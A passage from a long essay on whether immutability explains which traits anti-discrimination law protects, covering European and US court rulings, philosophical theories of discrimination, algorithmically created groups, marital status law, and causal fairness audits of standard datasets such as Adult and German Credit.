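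Ganty and Kochenov (2022) accuse the court of blaming the victims for not making the effort to become citizens, and so undermining anti-discrimination law. They also object that it inverted the "very weighty reasons" test by varying its strictness with the context. The judgment leaves it unclear how the court decides which traits are mutable, a question that critics were still raising in 2025. Stoyanova (2025), in *Discrimination Based on Immigration Status under the ECHR*, calls immigration status a "conceptually underdeveloped" ground and examines how the court combines factual arguments with normative ones. The argument from choice needs both, because the fact that the applicants could have naturalised would not settle the moral question of whether Latvia could fairly expect them to do so in return for an equal pension.

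The ruling had other grounds that are easier to defend. The applicants kept their basic pensions and any benefits based on their own contributions, and the court doubted that Latvia had to pay for work done in another republic under Soviet rule. The judges also accepted that Latvia could have a legitimate aim in protecting its constitutional identity after what it regards as an illegal occupation, as the title of Nugraha (2023), *Protection of Constitutional Identity as a Legitimate Aim for Differential Treatment*, indicates. None of these grounds depends on the applicants having chosen anything. If they justify the pension rule, the court didn't need to appeal to choice, and if they fall short, it is hard to see how the option of naturalising could complete the justification, given what the same court had said in *Andrejeva*.

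American law can protect foreigners from discrimination even when they could choose to avoid it. In *Nyquist v. Mauclet* (1977), the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that denied student aid to resident foreigners unless they had applied for citizenship or promised to do so. The Court treated the law as discrimination against foreigners even though the students could have qualified by signing a form.

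### Transgender status in the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court returned to immutability in two recent cases about transgender people. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), it upheld a Tennessee law that stops doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to help them live as a gender different from their sex. The majority held that the law classifies patients by age and medical use, so it needed only a rational basis. The majority therefore did not decide whether laws that classify people by transgender status deserve closer scrutiny.

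Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued in a concurring opinion that transgender people are not a "suspect class". The Court's test for such a class considers whether a group has "obvious, immutable, or distinguishing characteristics" that make it discrete, whether it has historically suffered discrimination, and whether it is a minority or politically powerless. Barrett wrote that transgender status cannot be ascertained at birth, since the plaintiffs began to feel distress about their sex at different ages, some only at puberty. She also noted that some people "detransition", meaning they go back to identifying with their sex. She considered the group too varied to be discrete, and would in future require a suspect class to have a history of discrimination by law, not just by private people.

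Neither of Barrett's facts about immutability shows that anyone chooses to be transgender or can stop at will. Some inherited diseases also appear only at puberty or later. That some people's identities shift shows that the group's membership can change over time, not that a given person could change her identity. Barrett also did not consider whether people should have to change their gender identity, which would be the main issue under the wider test.

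Justice Samuel Alito reached the same conclusion but gave immutability a smaller role. He wrote that no single characteristic is enough to entitle a group to closer scrutiny. Age is immutable, for example, but the Court has refused to treat the elderly as a suspect class because they have not faced a comparable history of unequal treatment. In 1985 it also refused to extend closer scrutiny to people with intellectual disabilities, while accepting that they are "immutably" different and that some of the discrimination against them is invidious. The Court does protect foreigners, whose status can change, from state laws, but on Alito's account this is mainly because immigration is a federal matter. Under US constitutional law, then, immutability is neither necessary nor sufficient for special protection.

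In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for intermediate scrutiny without claiming that transgender status is immutable. She cited a history of discrimination, including local bans on cross-dressing from 1843 onward, and the group's lack of political power, and said that being transgender has no bearing on a person's ability to contribute to society. She replied to Barrett and Alito that most races and ethnic groups are just as varied as transgender people and that their members are not always easy to recognise.

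In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, decided on 30 June 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that reserve girls' and women's school sports teams for people who are biologically female. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, treated the laws as classifications by sex and held that they passed intermediate scrutiny because they served safety and fair competition. He did not decide which level of scrutiny applies to classifications by transgender status, because he thought these laws would pass either way. He noted that barring transgender students from a mixed team would raise a different issue, so the Court may have to decide the level of scrutiny in a future case.

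Kavanaugh quoted *Frontiero*'s description of sex as immutable as evidence that "sex" meant biological sex and not gender identity in the early 1970s, when Congress banned sex discrimination in education. The quotation thus helped to define who counts as a woman for the purposes of a school team. Brennan had originally used the description to explain why women deserved protection, arguing that the law should rarely treat people differently because of sex.

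Thomas and Sotomayor again disagreed about transgender status. In a separate concurrence, Thomas described it as gender dysphoria, the medical term for distress at a mismatch between gender identity and sex, and called this a "mutable mental state" unlike the immutable traits of race, sex and national origin. He compared it to mental illness and immigration status, which receive only rational-basis review. Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, repeated in a footnote that transgender people qualify for closer scrutiny, again citing past discrimination and the trait's irrelevance to ability. Across the two cases, three justices have rejected closer scrutiny and three have supported it. Kavanaugh, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch have not taken a position.

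### One principle for employment law?

Two American law professors disagree about whether immutability can explain the law as a whole. Hoffman (2011), in *The Importance of Immutability in Employment Discrimination Law*, argues that immutability comes closest to unifying the traits that federal employment law protects, which she lists as race, colour, national origin, sex, pregnancy, religion, age, disability, genetic information and citizenship status. She calls a trait immutable if it is an accident of birth, if it cannot be changed, or if it is so fundamental to identity that workers should not have to change it.

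Hoffman considers two rival explanations. One is that the law protects minorities with a history of discrimination. This doesn't fit genetic information well, because Congress banned its use in 2008 despite little evidence that employers were using it against anyone. The other is that the law stops employers from considering traits irrelevant to the job. But a disability can affect how someone does a job, and employers must then make reasonable accommodations for it.

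Her definition covers the list only because a trait can qualify in several ways. The table shows how each part of the definition applies to some federally protected traits.

| Trait | Accident of birth? | Unchangeable? | Fundamental to identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic information | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Religion | Often, when parents pass it on | No | Yes, for many believers |
| Pregnancy | No | No, it is temporary | For some women |
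| Citizenship status | Usually | Often not | For some people |
| Union membership | No | No | For some members |

No column has a clear "yes" for every trait. Union membership is not on Hoffman's list, but Clarke includes it, along with military service, among the traits that federal employment law protects. Both are usually matters of choice in the United States. Hoffman could reasonably say that these protections serve other aims, namely collective bargaining and recruitment. But religion and pregnancy could then be given separate explanations too, which would leave fewer protected traits for immutability to unify.

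Hoffman concedes that immutability doesn't explain which traits the law leaves out. In 2011 federal law gave workers no express protection for sexual orientation, appearance, parental status, marital status or political affiliation, though it protected fringe religions such as white supremacist ones. She concludes that the statutes lack coherence and hopes that attention to immutability will lead Congress to protect more traits. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court has since extended protection to sexual orientation without needing to find it immutable. The Court held that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has treated him differently because of his sex.

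Clarke thinks that both the narrow and the wide forms of immutability distract from the proper aim of employment discrimination law, which is to target unreasonable and systemic bias. The narrow form excuses people for accidents of birth, which implies that employers may hold other traits against them. She argues that the wide form keeps this division between the blameless and the blameworthy, and adds a judgement about which traits are important enough to deserve respect. Judges who call a trait fundamental to personhood often give no reason.

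She tests this on obesity, pregnancy and criminal records, which courts often refuse to protect because they see them as chosen. The role of blame is clearest with criminal records. Nobody can undo a past conviction, so a court that cared only about whether people can change a trait would have to call it immutable, but courts hesitate to protect people with convictions because they blame them for the crime. Obesity is a problem for the wider test too. Many fat people don't regard their weight as central to who they are, and some would gladly lose it, but an employer who rejects them for it may still be acting on prejudice.

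The charge of hidden moral judgement fits some courts better than it fits the majority in *Corbiere*, which openly made a claim about what the state may expect of people and gave reasons why moving back to a reserve was too much to expect. Clarke's alternative also requires moral judgement, since someone has to decide which biases are unreasonable. Her better point is that under the wider test, courts judge the claimant instead of the employer. A court applying it to the dreadlocks case would have to decide how much Chastity Jones's hair mattered to her identity. A Black woman who wore dreadlocks only because they were easy to look after might lose where Jones would win, even though the employer had treated them the same way.

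## Explanations of protection that do not rely on immutability

Clarke wanted courts to examine the employer's bias instead of the claimant's identity. Several philosophers and legal scholars also explain protection without asking what a person chose or could change. Some look at how a society treats a group, and others at how a decision-maker treats an individual. They all agree about race and differ only on other traits, such as eye colour, intelligence, religion, poverty and membership of an advantaged group.

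### Traits that shape social life

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination concerns socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if people's belief that someone belongs to it affects how they treat that person in many areas of life. Race affects hiring, housing and policing, while eye colour affects almost nothing. This definition explains why a bank need not check its loans for bias by star sign. It also covers religion, whether or not believers could give up their faith, and men as well as women, since sex affects how people treat both.

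Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that an employer who refuses to hire green-eyed people may act as badly as one who discriminates, but he doesn't call this discrimination and thinks such quirks seldom do serious harm. Foran (2022), in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, replies that losing a job because of hair colour can be a serious harm. A defender could answer that racial prejudice does more harm because people meet it repeatedly. But if each employer adds only a tiny amount to the total harm, it is hard to say what any one of them did wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

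Genetic information is harder for salience to explain. US law forbids employers and health insurers to use it, yet people with a gene that raises their risk of disease are not a noticeable group in daily life. Wachter cites Eidelson, another philosopher of discrimination, for this example, and Lippert-Rasmussen for the view that such a group should not have protection. A defender of salience could plausibly say that the ban has a different purpose, such as letting people take medical tests without fear. But then salience does not explain the whole list of legally protected attributes any better than immutability does.

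### Groups that have been kept down

Salience doesn't distinguish the groups that lose from the groups that gain. Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that a trait's social meaning is what matters, and that this depends on whether people with the trait have a history of mistreatment or are at a disadvantage now. Seating pupils by race at a school assembly would recall segregation, while seating them by surname is not troubling.

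Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean someone, an act must express that the person has a lower moral status, as a well-placed observer would interpret it, whatever the discriminator intended. The discriminator must also have power over the victim. An employee who insults an employer's religion shows disrespect but does not demean the employer in this sense. Moreau objects that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group, although neither has power over the other. Hellman could say that men's higher standing in society is a form of power, but then the power condition would add little to the first.

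Khaitan's theory requires a gap between groups that is substantial, lasting and not confined to one area of life. The gap can have any cause, even a natural disaster. On this theory, the law protects sex because women are disadvantaged, but most laws on sex discrimination protect men too. Khaitan says the law extends the protection to men in order to be seen as even-handed. Foran finds this odd, because protecting men makes it harder to close the gap, for example by ruling out quotas for women. He thinks the law protects men because it is also wrong to refuse a man a job for being a man. His explanation is simpler, and he can still say that discrimination against women usually does more damage.

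Foran also imagines a Northern Ireland in which Catholics and Protestants are as hostile to each other as they were at the height of the Troubles, but equally rich, powerful and likely to suffer discrimination. Neither group is disadvantaged relative to the other, so Khaitan's condition would leave religion unprotected. Khaitan could accept that result, but it is hard to believe that a Catholic turned away by a Protestant landlord would have no claim just because a Catholic landlord does the same to a Protestant.

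Intelligence causes the opposite problem. People of below-average intelligence tend to live shorter lives and have lower incomes, so they seem to meet the condition, yet few people object when universities select students by ability. Defenders of the group-disadvantage view could treat intelligence as the law treats disability, by forbidding employers from considering it unless the job requires it. Foran thinks such a rule would transform the economy. It might at least stop warehouses from using reasoning tests to choose packers.

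### Respect for the individual

Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) defines discrimination as treating one person worse than another because of a difference between them, and it counts almost any difference rather than listing specific traits. Discrimination is wrong, on this account, when it fails to respect the person's standing, either by giving their interests less weight than other people's or by failing to treat them as an individual who makes their own choices.

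The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a case that favours Eidelson's view. A man who dislikes women fires an employee because she is a woman. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his real reason, and the position of women in general is unchanged. He still seems to have wronged her. An account based on group disadvantage has trouble explaining why, but Eidelson can say that the man treated her sex as a reason to discount her interests.

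One objection is that bad reasons may reflect badly on a person's character without making the act wrong. A man who saves a drowning stranger in the hope of a reward still acts permissibly. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends this general point but treats discrimination as an exception. A more serious problem is that Eidelson's account doesn't settle which traits lawmakers should list. Refusing green-eyed applicants could be as disrespectful as refusing Muslims. Eidelson can reply that he is explaining a moral wrong, and that a legislature may have practical reasons to forbid only its common forms.

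In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) turns part of this account into a test for algorithms. The test concerns the failure to treat people as individuals, because it is unclear what it would mean for software to deny someone's equal worth. In one example, a landlord assumes from an applicant's religion that they will not pay the rent, despite evidence of a secure job and good references, and so gives religion more weight than it deserves.

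Let Y be 1 if the event that a model predicts happens, such as a road accident, and let Ŷ be 1 if the model predicts it. For a person with attribute a and features x, the effect of the attribute on the event, compared with not having it (a′), is:

α_Y = P(Y_a = 1 | A = a, X = x) − P(Y_{a′} = 1 | A = a, X = x)

Write α_Ŷ for the same difference with Ŷ in place of Y. The prediction is fair if:

α_Ŷ ≤ α_Y

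Suppose a severe visual impairment raises a driver's chance of an accident by 25 percentage points. A licensing model may then raise its prediction by up to 25 points because of the impairment, but not by 40. Counterfactual fairness would forbid both increases because it allows the impairment no effect on the prediction.

The test works well for eyesight but badly for race. Beigang assumes that ethnicity has no effect on whether people repay loans. But impaired eyesight affects accidents through a person's ability to drive, so the test must count indirect effects. If employers' prejudice makes Black workers more likely to default, the test would therefore let a lender mark them down by the full amount of that effect. Hellman gives a better answer, that decision-makers have a duty not to compound earlier injustice. Wachter mentions Hellman's example that insurers should not charge victims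 of domestic abuse more, even if past abuse accurately predicts ill health.

### Irrelevance combined with prejudice

Foran thinks that a trait deserves legal protection if it meets two conditions. First, it must generally have no bearing on a person's moral status. Second, it must be socially salient, in that many people regard some of those who have it as inferior, perhaps unconsciously. Race, sex and religion meet both conditions. Hair colour meets only the first, because it attracts too little prejudice, and being a murderer meets only the second, because it is morally relevant.

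Immutability plays no part in this test. Foran argues that courts that protect traits no one should have to change have in effect abandoned immutability, because they must first decide that the trait shouldn't count against anyone. He also doesn't think importance to identity can replace immutability, since some people care more about their football team than about their race. Supporting a team would qualify for protection only where it attracts serious prejudice, as he says it does in Glasgow.

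He also explains why the law protects Christians in a mainly Christian country. Religion is on the list because prejudice about it is common, even if its victims are usually minorities. Once religion is listed, a Christian whom an employer rejects for her faith can use the law too, because the employer has wronged her in much the same way.

Foran's answer about intelligence is his weakest. He says there is little evidence of widespread prejudice against people of below-average intelligence, apart from those with a disability, whom the law already protects. His claim about prejudice is doubtful, given how many common insults refer to stupidity. Intelligence also has no bearing on a person's moral status, so if the prejudice is widespread, his test would protect intelligence. He would then need the same exceptions for relevant job requirements as Khaitan does.

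The table shows whether each account would protect people from being treated worse because of a trait. Eidelson's account has no column because his answer in every row would be that it depends on how the decision-maker reasoned.

| Trait | Immutability | Social salience | Group disadvantage | Foran's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eye colour | Yes | No | No | No |
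| Low intelligence | Largely | Arguably | Yes | He says no |
| Religion | Only in the wider sense | Yes | Only if some faiths fare worse | Yes |
| Poverty | Family background, yes; current income, partly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Being white or male | Yes | Yes | Not in itself | Yes |

A defender of immutability can avoid protecting eye colour by saying that immutability is necessary for protection but not sufficient. As Foran points out, religion is then the more damaging counterexample, because it is protected even though people can change it. This refutes the claim of necessity unless the defender falls back on the wider legal test.

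### Should the law protect poor people?

Most discrimination laws don't cover poverty and social class, or courts seldom apply them to such cases. *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle* (Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2024) begins with a patient in a scruffy leather jacket who visits a doctor in a working-class district. The doctor is brusque until the patient mentions being a university professor, then takes a closer look at the file. In a US survey the paper cites, patients named education or income as the second most common basis of discrimination in health care, after race.

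They argue that the main reasons for forbidding discrimination by race, caste and sex apply equally to class:

- Discrimination helps to keep a group in a low social position. Americans often stereotype poor people as lazy, as they do Black people.
- It demeans people. Interviewers in India have asked graduates of elite universities about their family background, and the graduates sensed that a poor one counted against them.
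- It adds to disadvantages that already come together. Poor people tend to have worse health, fewer opportunities and less self-respect.
- It makes people treat a trait as a cost when they plan their lives. A working-class student may have to consider how others at university will react to her accent.

Class, broadly defined, includes accent, tastes and social connections as well as money. It also includes the class a person was born into, and research in Britain has linked a working-class background to lower pay even among people who have risen socially. Basing protection on immutability would give odd results here. It would clearly protect a wealthy lawyer whose parents were cleaners, since nobody chooses their parents, but it would give a weaker claim to someone from a rich family who gambled the money away and now sleeps in a hostel. Yet a shopkeeper who turns away anyone who looks poor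 would be more likely to reject the second person.

One objection is that prices routinely exclude poor people. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen distinguish a shop that refuses to serve a homeless person who can't pay from one that refuses a homeless person who can. Only the second expresses contempt or relies on a stereotype. They also reply that progressive taxes classify people by income, not class, and that a law could in any case make an exception for redistribution, as India and South Africa do for affirmative action. A lender could similarly consider an applicant's ability to repay while checking that it treats equally creditworthy people from different backgrounds alike.

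Indirect discrimination is the harder problem. It occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disproportionate disadvantage without adequate justification, and laws that forbid direct discrimination usually forbid it too. Employers who favor applicants with unpaid internships would have to justify this, because poor applicants can't afford to work for nothing. Inheritance laws and some American states' refusal to expand public health insurance could also be challenged. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen don't say whether to accept this result or give up one of the widely shared beliefs that lead to it. Their argument suggests that a trait may be missing from a legal list simply because protecting it would be expensive.

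### Groups that algorithms create

None of these accounts was designed for groups that software creates. Wachter describes familiar groups, such as dog owners, but also groups defined by mouse movements or by pixels in a photograph, which have no name in any language. Dutch insurers have charged more for flats with certain number and letter combinations, such as 4A, and lenders can judge applicants by how fast they scroll through a website or whether they use capital letters.

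Such groups fail most of the usual tests for protection. They have no history of oppression, hardly anyone thinks that dog owners are morally inferior, and a cluster may exist only briefly before the software sorts people differently. The European Court of Justice is also unlikely to add them to its list, since it has refused to add even obesity and chronic illness. But membership can still cost someone a loan or a job. Wachter argues that five features put it beyond a person's control:

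- **Opacity:** people do not know which group they are in or what defines it.
- **Vagueness:** a bank may say that it considers online behaviour without saying what good behaviour would be.
- **Instability:** the criteria change as the system learns, so people cannot plan around them.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** a system may record eye movements or heartbeat, which people barely control and may not know it is measuring.
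- **Lack of a social concept:** people cannot understand or change a pattern that has no meaning outside the software.

She calls such traits artificially immutable because of these features. In her view, good criteria are stable and transparent, have a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision, and are ethically acceptable.

However, most of the five features describe the procedure rather than the person. A bank manager who kept the lending rules secret and changed them every week would make even income immutable in this sense. Publishing stable rules would remove the problem for dog owners, but not for people who get lower scores from an interview program because of how their eyes move. Wachter also accepts some decisions based on traits that people can't control, and says that artificial immutability doesn't settle whether using a trait is justified. As a test of who deserves protection,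 it would therefore cover too many traits, as the older argument did by including talent.

It works better as a reason to make decision-makers justify their criteria. Wachter proposes a "right to reasonable inferences", under which a lender would have to show in advance that its data are acceptable, relevant and reliable. That would help a rejected dog owner without making dog ownership a protected characteristic. It would also avoid a practical problem for fairness analysts. When an analyst compares two models, a cluster created by one of them is not a pre-treatment variable, because its members change when the lender changes the model. The analyst would have to fix the membership under one model before comparing results.

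Wachter's theory is most persuasive where many firms use the same system. She cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that a single arbitrary decision may not matter morally, but excluding the same people on a large scale requires justification. Even if most banks and employers bought software that rejected people who scroll fast, those people would not be socially salient, because nobody would perceive them as a group. Khaitan's condition about disadvantage handles this case better, since it doesn't require people to know they belong to the group.

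### What each account would put on an analyst's list

A bank's analyst who relied on social salience would list race, sex, religion, age, disability and class, and would check whether any group within each category was treated worse. Because salience depends on how others see a person, the analyst would ideally record the race or religion that the loan officer believed the applicant had. Foran's test would produce a similar list, but would require evidence of prejudice, such as surveys of public attitudes.

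Under a group-disadvantage view, an analyst deciding which attributes are sensitive would start with statistics on income, health and housing. The list of attributes would vary by country, with caste near the top in India, and it would change as gaps between groups opened or closed. A lower approval rate for white applicants would not be a concern in itself where white people are better off.

Under Eidelson's account, the analyst would examine the lender's reasoning instead of drawing up a fixed list of sensitive attributes. Any input could be a problem if the model gave it too much weight and ignored evidence about the individual. This approach is the most demanding because the analyst would have to estimate how much each trait affects repayment.

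On the narrow immutability view, the list of sensitive attributes would include race, sex, genetic information and parents' occupation, along with eye colour and month of birth. It would leave out religion, as do the datasets that Simson and colleagues reviewed. An analyst who relied on immutability could regard that omission as harmless, but on the salience view and on Foran's, religion is one of the main traits to check.

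## Marital status: protected, partly chosen and open to change

Religion is only a partial problem for the argument from immutability, since many people inherit their faith and few would give it up to get a loan. Marital status is a harder case because several legal systems protect it, even though adults usually choose whether to marry and can divorce. The policies that analysts study sometimes lead people to marry or divorce.

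### Where the law protects it

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin and age two years later. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the Act's original purpose was to remedy widespread credit discrimination against women. Banks often wanted a husband's signature before they would lend to a wife, and a divorced or widowed woman could discover that the couple's credit history was in her husband's name alone.

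Lenders still may not refuse people because of their marital status, but the Act may now prohibit less than it did. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules under the Act, amended them in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026), explains that the amendment deletes every reference to "disparate impact", the American term for indirect discrimination. Suppose a bank requires applicants to have lived at the same address for five years, and this excludes many more divorced people than married ones. The bank has not breached the Act under the CFPB's new reading, though the firm adds that courts may disagree.

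The amendment's effective date was 21 July 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Their lawsuit is the second such challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

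American employment law is less protective, because Title VII does not list marital status. *Position: Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) notes that California protects it at work, while federal law does so only in credit. A separate federal statute also covers the federal government's own employees. Under Title VII, a worker can win a claim over marital status only if the employer's rule treats the sexes differently. In *Sprogis v. United Air Lines* (1971), for example, a federal appeals court ruled for a flight attendant dismissed for marrying, because the airline let its male staff marry.

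Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination at work for being married or in a civil partnership, but not for being single, divorced or widowed. This rule descends from a 1975 law that protected married workers against practices such as forced resignation. Until 1946, the British civil service generally made women resign when they married, and many private employers did the same. The rule cannot be derived from immutability, because it leaves out widows, who had less say over their status than wives did.

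British tribunals also interpret the rule narrowly. In *Ellis v Bacon* (2023), a company dismissed a director while she was divorcing its majority shareholder. The appeal tribunal held that she had to show the company had acted because she was married, not because of whom she was married to.

### The Canadian reasoning about control

Canada's Charter of Rights does not mention marital status, so in *Miron v. Trudel* (1995) the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Charter protected it anyway. John Miron and Jocelyne Valliere lived together with their children. Miron was hurt in a car whose driver had no insurance, and he claimed under Valliere's policy, which covered the policyholder's "spouse". The insurer refused because the couple were not married. The court ruled for them by five votes to four. It extended the policy to unmarried partners by adopting a wider definition of "spouse" that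 Ontario had since introduced.

Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted that people are free in theory to marry or not. But she reasoned that in practice marital status is often outside a person's effective control, because a partner may be unwilling or there may be legal, financial or religious obstacles. She compared it to citizenship, which people also control only partly.

However, lack of control was not decisive. Alexi's *What is the test for discrimination under s. 15 of the Charter?* quotes McLachlin, who names the essential elements as a violation of dignity and freedom, a history of disadvantage for the group, and the danger of decisions based on stereotypes. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Analogous Grounds* (2019) likewise lists control as only one of several factors that Canadian courts consider.

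The four dissenting judges thought marital status was relevant to the benefits, because spouses have a legal duty to support each other and the benefits replaced that support. McLachlin replied that a relevant distinction can still be discriminatory. She seems right on the facts, since Miron's injury cost his family income whether or not he was married.

The court considered choice again in *Quebec v. A* (2013). A woman who had lived with a wealthy man and had three children with him could not claim support for herself or a share of his property, because Quebec gave those rights only to spouses. Five of the nine judges found that this was discrimination. The law survived because McLachlin, one of the five, thought Quebec could justify it as a way of letting couples choose whether to accept the obligations of marriage. That reasoning is weakest when one partner wanted to marry and could not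 persuade the other, which is the situation McLachlin had described in *Miron*.

### A counterexample to immutability

Philosophers use marital status to show that a trait need not be immutable for discrimination to be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry pairs it with religion for this purpose. The argument is short:

1. If only immutable traits can be grounds of discrimination, nobody can discriminate by marital status, which people typically choose and can change.
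2. A bank that refuses a woman a loan because she is divorced discriminates against her.
3. Immutability is therefore not necessary for discrimination.

The entry cites a 2013 article by the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen. The main example in his draft *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011) is a religious convert who could convert again, and who is therefore responsible both for acquiring her faith and for keeping it.

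Defenders of immutability can reply that marital status is partly unchosen, since no one chooses to be widowed and no one can marry without a willing partner. This is true, but it supports their case more for some marital statuses than for others.

| Status | Can one person bring it about alone? | Can one person end it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Never married | Everyone starts here | No, it takes a willing partner |
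| Married | No | Usually, by divorcing |
| Divorced | Usually | No, it takes a new partner |
| Widowed | No | No, it takes a new partner |

The reply works best for widows and worst for married women, who agreed to marry and can usually get a divorce. By this test, an employer who dismisses women when they marry does less wrong than one who rejects widows. But Britain came to protect marital status because employers dismissed women for marrying. A defender could say that no one should have to divorce to keep a job, and that marriage is therefore constructively immutable. This is convincing, but it depends on what an employer may reasonably demand, not on what the employee could do.

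Thomsen also objects more generally that responsibility for acquiring a trait depends on a person's history, and it is hard to think of a trait that nobody could acquire against their will. One loan applicant may be divorced because she left her husband, and another because her husband left her. If protection depended on past responsibility, only the second would deserve it. A lender would have to investigate every marriage to tell them apart, and a list of protected traits can't work that way. A defender of the immutability criterion could consider only whether people can change the trait now, but Thomsen sees no reason for luck egalitarians to ignore the past.

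Thomsen concludes that no trait is special in itself, and that laws should perhaps say which uses of a trait are wrong instead of listing traits. Marital status supports this suggestion better than race does. A government that pays a pension to widows, or a court that divides property between spouses, has to know who was married. A bank seldom has as good a reason to consider marital status when deciding whether someone can repay a loan. But under Thomsen's approach legislators would have to foresee each wrongful use, whereas listing a trait also covers uses that nobody anticipated.

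### Causes on both sides

Age, religion, sex and income all affect who marries and who stays married. Marital status is therefore not a root node in any realistic causal graph, and ancestral closure would make income sensitive too.

Income is both a cause and an effect of marital status. A causal graph cannot contain a loop, so the analyst has to date the variables. For example, income in 2023 affects marital status in 2024, which affects income in 2025. A lender that excluded both the causes and the descendants of marital status could use neither income figure.

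One response is that closure is too strict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a landlord rejects a tenant because of her religion, which her parents taught her and had learned from their own parents. The grandparents' teaching helps explain why she lost the flat, but it would be odd to say that the landlord rejected her because of it. Similarly, a lender that considers an applicant's income is not considering her marriage just because income once affected whether she married. Closure is still useful against a lender that uses a cause as a substitute for the trait, such as the one that refused anyone with a Black mother. An analyst could reasonably keep income as a permitted input and check whether the lender gives it more weight than its link to repayment justifies.

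Sex can also affect income through marital status. Sex mostly does not change how likely people are to be married, since a marriage between a man and a woman adds one married person of each sex. It has more effect on widowhood, because women tend to outlive their husbands, and on how marriage affects earnings. If wives cut their working hours and husbands do not, marriage widens the pay gap between the sexes. Comparing only men and women of the same marital status misses the part of the gap that comes from widowhood, and the overall gap alone does not show that the gap differs between married and single people.

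### What the standard datasets can show

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, found a difference of this kind in the Adult census data. The outcome was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each woman they found the 15 most similar people in the data and compared the women among them with the men. They gave more weight to men whose other features were typical of women. If e(x) is the probability that someone with features x is a woman, a man with those features gets the weight:

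w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x))

In their illustration, 4 of 7 similar women and 3 of 8 similar men have low incomes, a gap of 19.6 percentage points. Suppose e(x) is 0.8 for the five men with high incomes and 0.5 for the other three. Each man with a high income then gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the weighted share of men with low incomes is 3/(3 + 20), or 13 per cent. The gap grows to 44.1 points because the men who most resemble women have high incomes.

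On this measure, married women had an advantage of 1.2 per cent over similar men, while all other women had a disadvantage of 20.2 per cent. Among clerical workers with short hours, the figures were 21.9 and 29.3 per cent. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that women with similar qualifications are treated differently just because of their marital status, and suggest that such results could be used as evidence in court.

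That claim is stronger than the figures support. Both figures compare women with men, so neither measures how marriage affects a woman's income. No single employer set these incomes, either. The data also leave out people who did no paid work. If wives with poor job prospects were more likely to stay at home, the wives in the data would be unusually good earners, and they would seem to have an advantage even if employers treated all women alike.

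The main file of the Adult data lists 13,193 husbands but only 1,568 wives. In the country there was one wife for each husband, and most American wives had jobs in 1994, when the Census Bureau collected the data. The strong link between sex and marriage in this dataset must therefore come largely from how its compilers selected people. That selection distorts any estimate from these records of how sex affects income through marriage.

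Qureshi and colleagues also used marital status to calculate e(x), because it correlates with both sex and income. But marriage cannot affect a person's sex, so it is not a confounder in the usual sense, and adjusting for it can hide discrimination. In one of their own tests, they relabelled a random 80 per cent of divorced people with high incomes as having low incomes. Most divorced people in the data are women, yet the measured discrimination against women fell, because the method attributed the lower incomes to divorce. Such an audit would therefore understate discrimination against women by a bank that penalised divorced applicants.

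The German Credit data, another standard test for fairness methods, describe 1,000 loans from the 1970s and record sex and marital status in a single variable. For years researchers used its codes to identify women. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the published key to these codes was wrong, and that one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. Nobody can tell whether the 310 borrowers with that code are men or women, so many published results about gender in these data are unreliable.

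### How policies and money change who is married

Clear evidence that policy can change marital status comes from Sweden, which decided in 1988 to abolish its widow's pension. Couples could keep some rights to it if they married before the end of 1989. The number of weddings rose from about 44,000 in 1988 to about 109,000 in 1989, and most of the increase came in December. The demographer Jan Hoem described the rush in *To Marry, Just in Case* (1991). A comparison of married and unmarried Swedes in January 1990 would have been between groups that the reform had already changed.

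Lotteries provide a cleaner test of the effect of money, because chance decides who wins. *Fortunate Families?* (2023), by David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and co-authors, compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Larger prizes made unmarried men more likely to marry and married men less likely to divorce. For women, the only clear effect was a higher risk of divorce in the first years after a win. *Lucky in Life, Unlucky in Love?* (2011), by Scott Hankins and Mark Hoekstra, found that in Florida an extra $25,000 to $50,000 made single women about 40 per cent less likely to marry and had no clear effect on divorce. The studies disagree on the details, but in both, money changed the marital status of some winners, and the effects differed between men and women.

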